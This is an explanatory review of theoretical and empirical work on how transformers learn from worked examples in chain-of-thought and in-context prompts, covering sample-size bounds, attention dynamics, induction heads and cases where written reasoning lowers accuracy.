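The formula comes from the size of the lead in each vote. A share α′ of the examples start from the query's pattern, and at least a share τ of those follow the correct path, so at any step at least α′τ of all examples vote for the right output. A rival gets at most 1 − ρ times as many votes, so the right output leads by at least α′τρ. Random variation in a share estimated from n examples is about 1/√n. This has to be smaller than the lead, so n must exceed (α′τρ)⁻². The factor log M keeps the chance of losing any of the votes small. The guarantee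 holds with high probability over the choice of examples.

The proof by Li and colleagues compares whole paths instead of single votes, and that comparison fails in their own example. It implies that a path with one wrong step has a share of at most 0.36 × 2/3 = 0.24, but the path 1 → 2 → 1 has a share of 0.32. Counting the votes at each step, as above, gives the same formula without this problem.

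If half of the examples start from each pattern, the formula gives about 278 for the two-step task, leaving out the logarithm and an unknown constant. By direct calculation, the model needs about 130 relevant columns, or 260 examples, for a 60–40 vote to be correct 99% of the time.

For longer tasks, the formula greatly overestimates how many examples are needed. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 60–40 vote between two patterns. τ falls to 0.006 and the formula gives nearly a million examples, whereas about 460 would be enough to win all ten votes 99% of the time. The formula counts only examples that have been correct at every step so far, but the model also uses correct steps from examples that went wrong earlier. The square on α′ looks unnecessary too. If only a tenth of the examples are relevant, the model needs ten times as many to collect the same number of votes, rather than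 the hundred times as many that the formula implies.

Theorem 3 covers ICL, where the same trained model is given a prompt with only inputs and final answers. The model succeeds only if the correct answer is the most common one for every input. Otherwise, the error stays above a fixed level however many examples the prompt contains. Training the model on such prompts wouldn't help, because the most common answer for some inputs would still be wrong.

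If the condition holds, the formula for the required number of examples has the same form as before, with τ and ρ now measured on final answers. ICL can still need many more examples than prompting with written steps. In a two-step task where each step is right 60% of the time, 52% of examples end with the correct answer, so ICL works, but by the formula it needs nine times as many examples. If each step is right 90% of the time, it needs only about 27% more.

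### Simulations and a test on GPT-4

Li and colleagues checked the theory on three-step tasks with 20 training patterns and 10 test patterns. The model needed more examples when α′, τ or ρ was smaller, as the theorem predicts. These results support the direction of each effect but not the exact formula. With ICL prompts, more examples reduced the error when the correct answer was the most common one, but otherwise the error stayed large.

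Attention also developed in the two predicted phases. The weight on columns from other steps fell to zero first, and then the weight on columns with the right step and pattern rose to nearly 1. In a transformer with three layers and two heads per layer, at least one head in each layer behaved this way on a two-step task. With the standard sine-wave position vectors, the right columns still received the most attention, but it was less concentrated on them. These results suggest that larger models can learn the same lookup, but showing that the answers depend on those heads would require blocking them.

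The researchers also gave GPT-4 arithmetic problems with four numbers and three unstated operations, which it had to infer from three worked examples. In one test, some examples displayed the wrong symbol for the last operation but gave the correct result. In another, some examples used the wrong operation in the first step and carried the wrong result forward. These are the accuracies over 50 prompts:

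| Wrong examples out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong last symbol, with steps | 100% | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| Wrong first result, with steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | not given |
| Wrong first result, answers only | 100% | 100% | 60% | not given |

The theorem can't explain GPT-4's perfect score when two of the three examples had wrong first results, because a vote on the first step should often have failed. If the examples still showed the right symbol next to the wrong result, GPT-4 could have copied the symbol and added the numbers itself. The model in the theorem can't do this because it can only copy outputs from the prompt.

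### Where the guarantee stops

Because the value matrix is fixed, this is a result about retrieval from the prompt. To answer a query about Lima that passes through Peru, the model needs a first step from Lima and a second step from Peru somewhere in the prompt. It generalises to new patterns but not to inputs missing from the examples. The two-hop models of Yao and colleagues instead retrieved facts from their weights.

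The guarantee also depends on the prompt format. All examples must have the same number of steps as the query, because the step numbers have to line up. The theory assumes that test prompts contain no more examples than training prompts did, so handling very noisy prompts requires long prompts both in training and at test time.

The most important assumption is that the correct output wins every vote. This assumption fails if the examples share a systematic mistake at even one step. In that case, adding more examples makes the model more certain of the wrong step.

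This assumption also favours CoT in the comparison with ICL. Li and colleagues require the correct step to be the most likely one throughout, which CoT needs, and treat the condition for ICL as an additional requirement. In practice, ICL's condition can hold when CoT's fails. Suppose most examples about Lima read "Lima, Chile, Andes", and even more examples read "Santiago, Chile, Atacama". With CoT, the model would write "Chile" and then "Atacama", although every example about Lima ends with the right answer. With ICL, it would answer "Andes".

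### Whether any overlap with the training patterns is enough

Theorem 2 requires each test pattern to overlap with the span of the training patterns by at least the order of 1/log(1/ε), which seems too little. As the proof is written, the attention score for a matching column is of order log(1/ε) times the square of the overlap. At the minimum overlap, the score is of order 1/log(1/ε), which shrinks as training improves, so the head would barely favour the matching columns. An overlap of fixed size would avoid this problem.

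The direction of the overlap may matter as well. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, derive exact attention scores for a similar one-layer model that learns linear functions from input–output examples. Its training inputs are K vectors v₁ to v_K at right angles. For a test vector u, the score for a matching example is proportional to

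(squared length of u's part inside the training span) − (u · v̄)²

where v̄ is the sum of the training vectors divided by √K, which gives it length 1. For a training vector, the expression equals 1 − 1/K. If the test vectors are perpendicular to the whole training span, every score is zero and the model spreads its attention evenly, which is no better than guessing. This confirms that some overlap is necessary.

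However, the score is also zero when u equals v̄, even though v̄ lies inside the training span. During training, the model learns to match each vector with itself and to push different vectors apart. These two effects cancel for v̄ because it is made of equal parts of all the training vectors.

Li and colleagues' theorem would allow such a pattern, but their proof assumes that the coefficients of the interference terms between training patterns sum to at most 1. For a pattern spread evenly over M training patterns, they sum to M − 1. Deng and colleagues' result covers single-step ICL with a different kind of task, so it doesn't prove that the CoT model fails in the same way. Testing the CoT model on the average of its training patterns would show whether it does.

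Deng and colleagues also looked for related effects in BERT, an older pretrained language model. They trained it on sentence pairs from fiction. Its error on government, telephone and magazine text increased as the text became less similar to fiction, but its error on travel writing only fluctuated. BERT classified the pairs without worked examples in the prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about ICL.

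### Inferring the task from the examples

A pretrained model can use steps that don't appear in the prompt. If the examples show that the task is to double a country's dialling code, the model can answer for Japan without an example about Japan. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that pretraining covered many tasks and treats the prompt as evidence about which of them the model now has to do. A perfectly pretrained model averages the predictions for these tasks, weighting each by the task's probability given the examples.

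Their bound splits the error into a part from imperfect pretraining and a part from the prompt. With n examples, the second part shrinks in proportion to

(number of rival tasks) × e^(−sn)

Here s measures how much examples from the true task differ from examples from the most similar rival task that gives different answers. It is a squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With 1,000 rivals and s = 0.1, about 115 examples reduce this expression to 0.01. The expression declines exponentially with the number of examples because they are independent, so the evidence against a wrong task multiplies with each one. The chance of a wrong majority in the theorem of Li and colleagues declines exponentially for the same reason.

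Hu and colleagues require the task, or one that gives the same answers, to have appeared in pretraining, and they allow only mild shifts in the query. Li and colleagues allow entirely new tasks on new patterns, as long as the prompt contains every step.

They also treat mistakes differently. Hu and colleagues assume the examples come from the true task's distribution. If that distribution includes mistakes, a model that infers the task perfectly will make the same mistakes at the same rate, which counts as success under the bound.

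This matters for self-consistency, a method in which the model writes many solutions and takes the most common final answer. Hu and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of solutions, provided that the desired answer is the most likely one under the task's distribution. The two-step example doesn't meet this condition. A model that sampled each step at its frequency in the examples would end at pattern 1 in 56% of its solutions, so the most common answer would be wrong. Choosing the most likely output at every step, as the model of Li and colleagues does, gives the right answer.

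Real models may not combine evidence in this way. Hu and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by Falck and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and other commercial models violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must satisfy, roughly that reordering the examples should not change the prediction much. Hu and colleagues reply that their theorem assumes a model pretrained on data of a particular form, and that commercial models may not meet this assumption. The experiment therefore need not contradict the theorem, but it is less certain that the bound describes those models.

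### Examples that show the order of the steps

A prompt can also show a model how to combine facts it learned separately. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained transformers on fragments of longer chains of letters with numerical values. Fixed rules connect neighbouring letters. For instance, B might always be A plus 1 and C always B plus 2. The training sequences mix these fragments with irrelevant letters, as in "A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1". In the test, the model has to write a complete chain, such as "A=100, B=101, C=103".

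Without worked examples, the model almost never wrote the letters in the right order, although it calculated the values correctly when given the preceding steps. One example of the complete chain sharply increased accuracy, even though training included no complete chains. More examples made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy, perhaps because they made the prompt less like the training data.

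Accuracy was poor when the fragments were less than about 0.3 times as long as the full chain and approached 100% once they reached that length. GPT-2-sized models with up to 36 layers showed the same pattern.

The number of layers and heads mattered too. On chains of five letters, with fragments of up to three, these are the shares of chains that were entirely right:

| Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy |
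|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 77.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 76.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 99.6% |

The model finds the next letter with an induction head, a pair of attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records which letters occur next to each other in the worked example. The later head finds the part of that example that matches the current letter and copies what comes next. The model of Li and colleagues needs only one layer because its prompt format already puts each input and its output in the same column.

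To find out where the model gets the values, Yin and Wang changed one earlier value in the current chain and tried to recover the new value from the hidden state at the next equals sign. They succeeded in 74 to 84% of cases when the changed value belonged to the letter that determines the next value, and in at most 12% otherwise. So the model seems to take the order from the example and the previous value from its own chain, and to compute the next value with a rule stored in its weights.

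If so, a wrong number in a worked example should do little harm, while a wrong order should mislead the model. Something similar may explain why wrong results didn't matter for GPT-4 but wrong symbols did. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic itself, but only the examples showed which operations to use.

### When written steps make answers worse

For an ideal Bayesian model, examples with steps are at least as useful on average as examples without them, because extra information can't make its average prediction worse. Hu and colleagues prove this and add that steps can still hurt on particular tasks. They tested GPT-4 on sums such as "Paris + Beijing = 118", where each city stands for its longitude, 2 for Paris and 116 for Beijing. The prompt contained ten examples, and the test had 200 questions:

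| Steps in the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Complete and relevant | 81.5% |
| True but irrelevant facts about the cities' populations | 2.5% |

Two other versions combined the irrelevant facts with some useful steps and scored 66% and 80%. The irrelevant facts were true, so checking each sentence for errors wouldn't have revealed the problem. These facts may have led GPT-4 to look for the answer in the wrong properties of the cities. A wrong step that correct examples outnumber could well do less damage than a true but irrelevant step that appears in every example.

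Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found that reasoning steps can also lower accuracy when the examples in the prompt contain none. Each prompt gave inputs and outputs that followed a hidden rule, such as a transformation of a grid or a list of numbers, and the model either answered immediately or reasoned first. Across 16 models and nine datasets, immediate answers were more accurate by 5.1 percentage points (roughly 30% against 25%). On two datasets where the number of examples could vary, the gap widened as that number rose from 3 to 15.

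This doesn't contradict the theorem of Li and colleagues, which covers examples that show every step. Here the model has to work out the rule and put it into words. On two datasets, the models were worse at stating the rule than at applying it once told it. On one of them, MiniSCAN, they both stated and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their answers after reasoning were right. Many correct answers therefore came with a wrong explanation, as if the models had recognised the pattern without being able to describe it.

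The reasoning also separates the examples from the answer. To measure the effect of this distance, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. When they moved the model's own reasoning in front of the examples, accuracy improved but stayed below that of immediate answers. On two datasets, the filler did less harm than real reasoning, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The wrong rules that the models wrote down probably misled them too.

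Models trained to reason at length had the same problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% and o1-mini 18.7%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 28.4% when it answered immediately. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be better at finding the rule.
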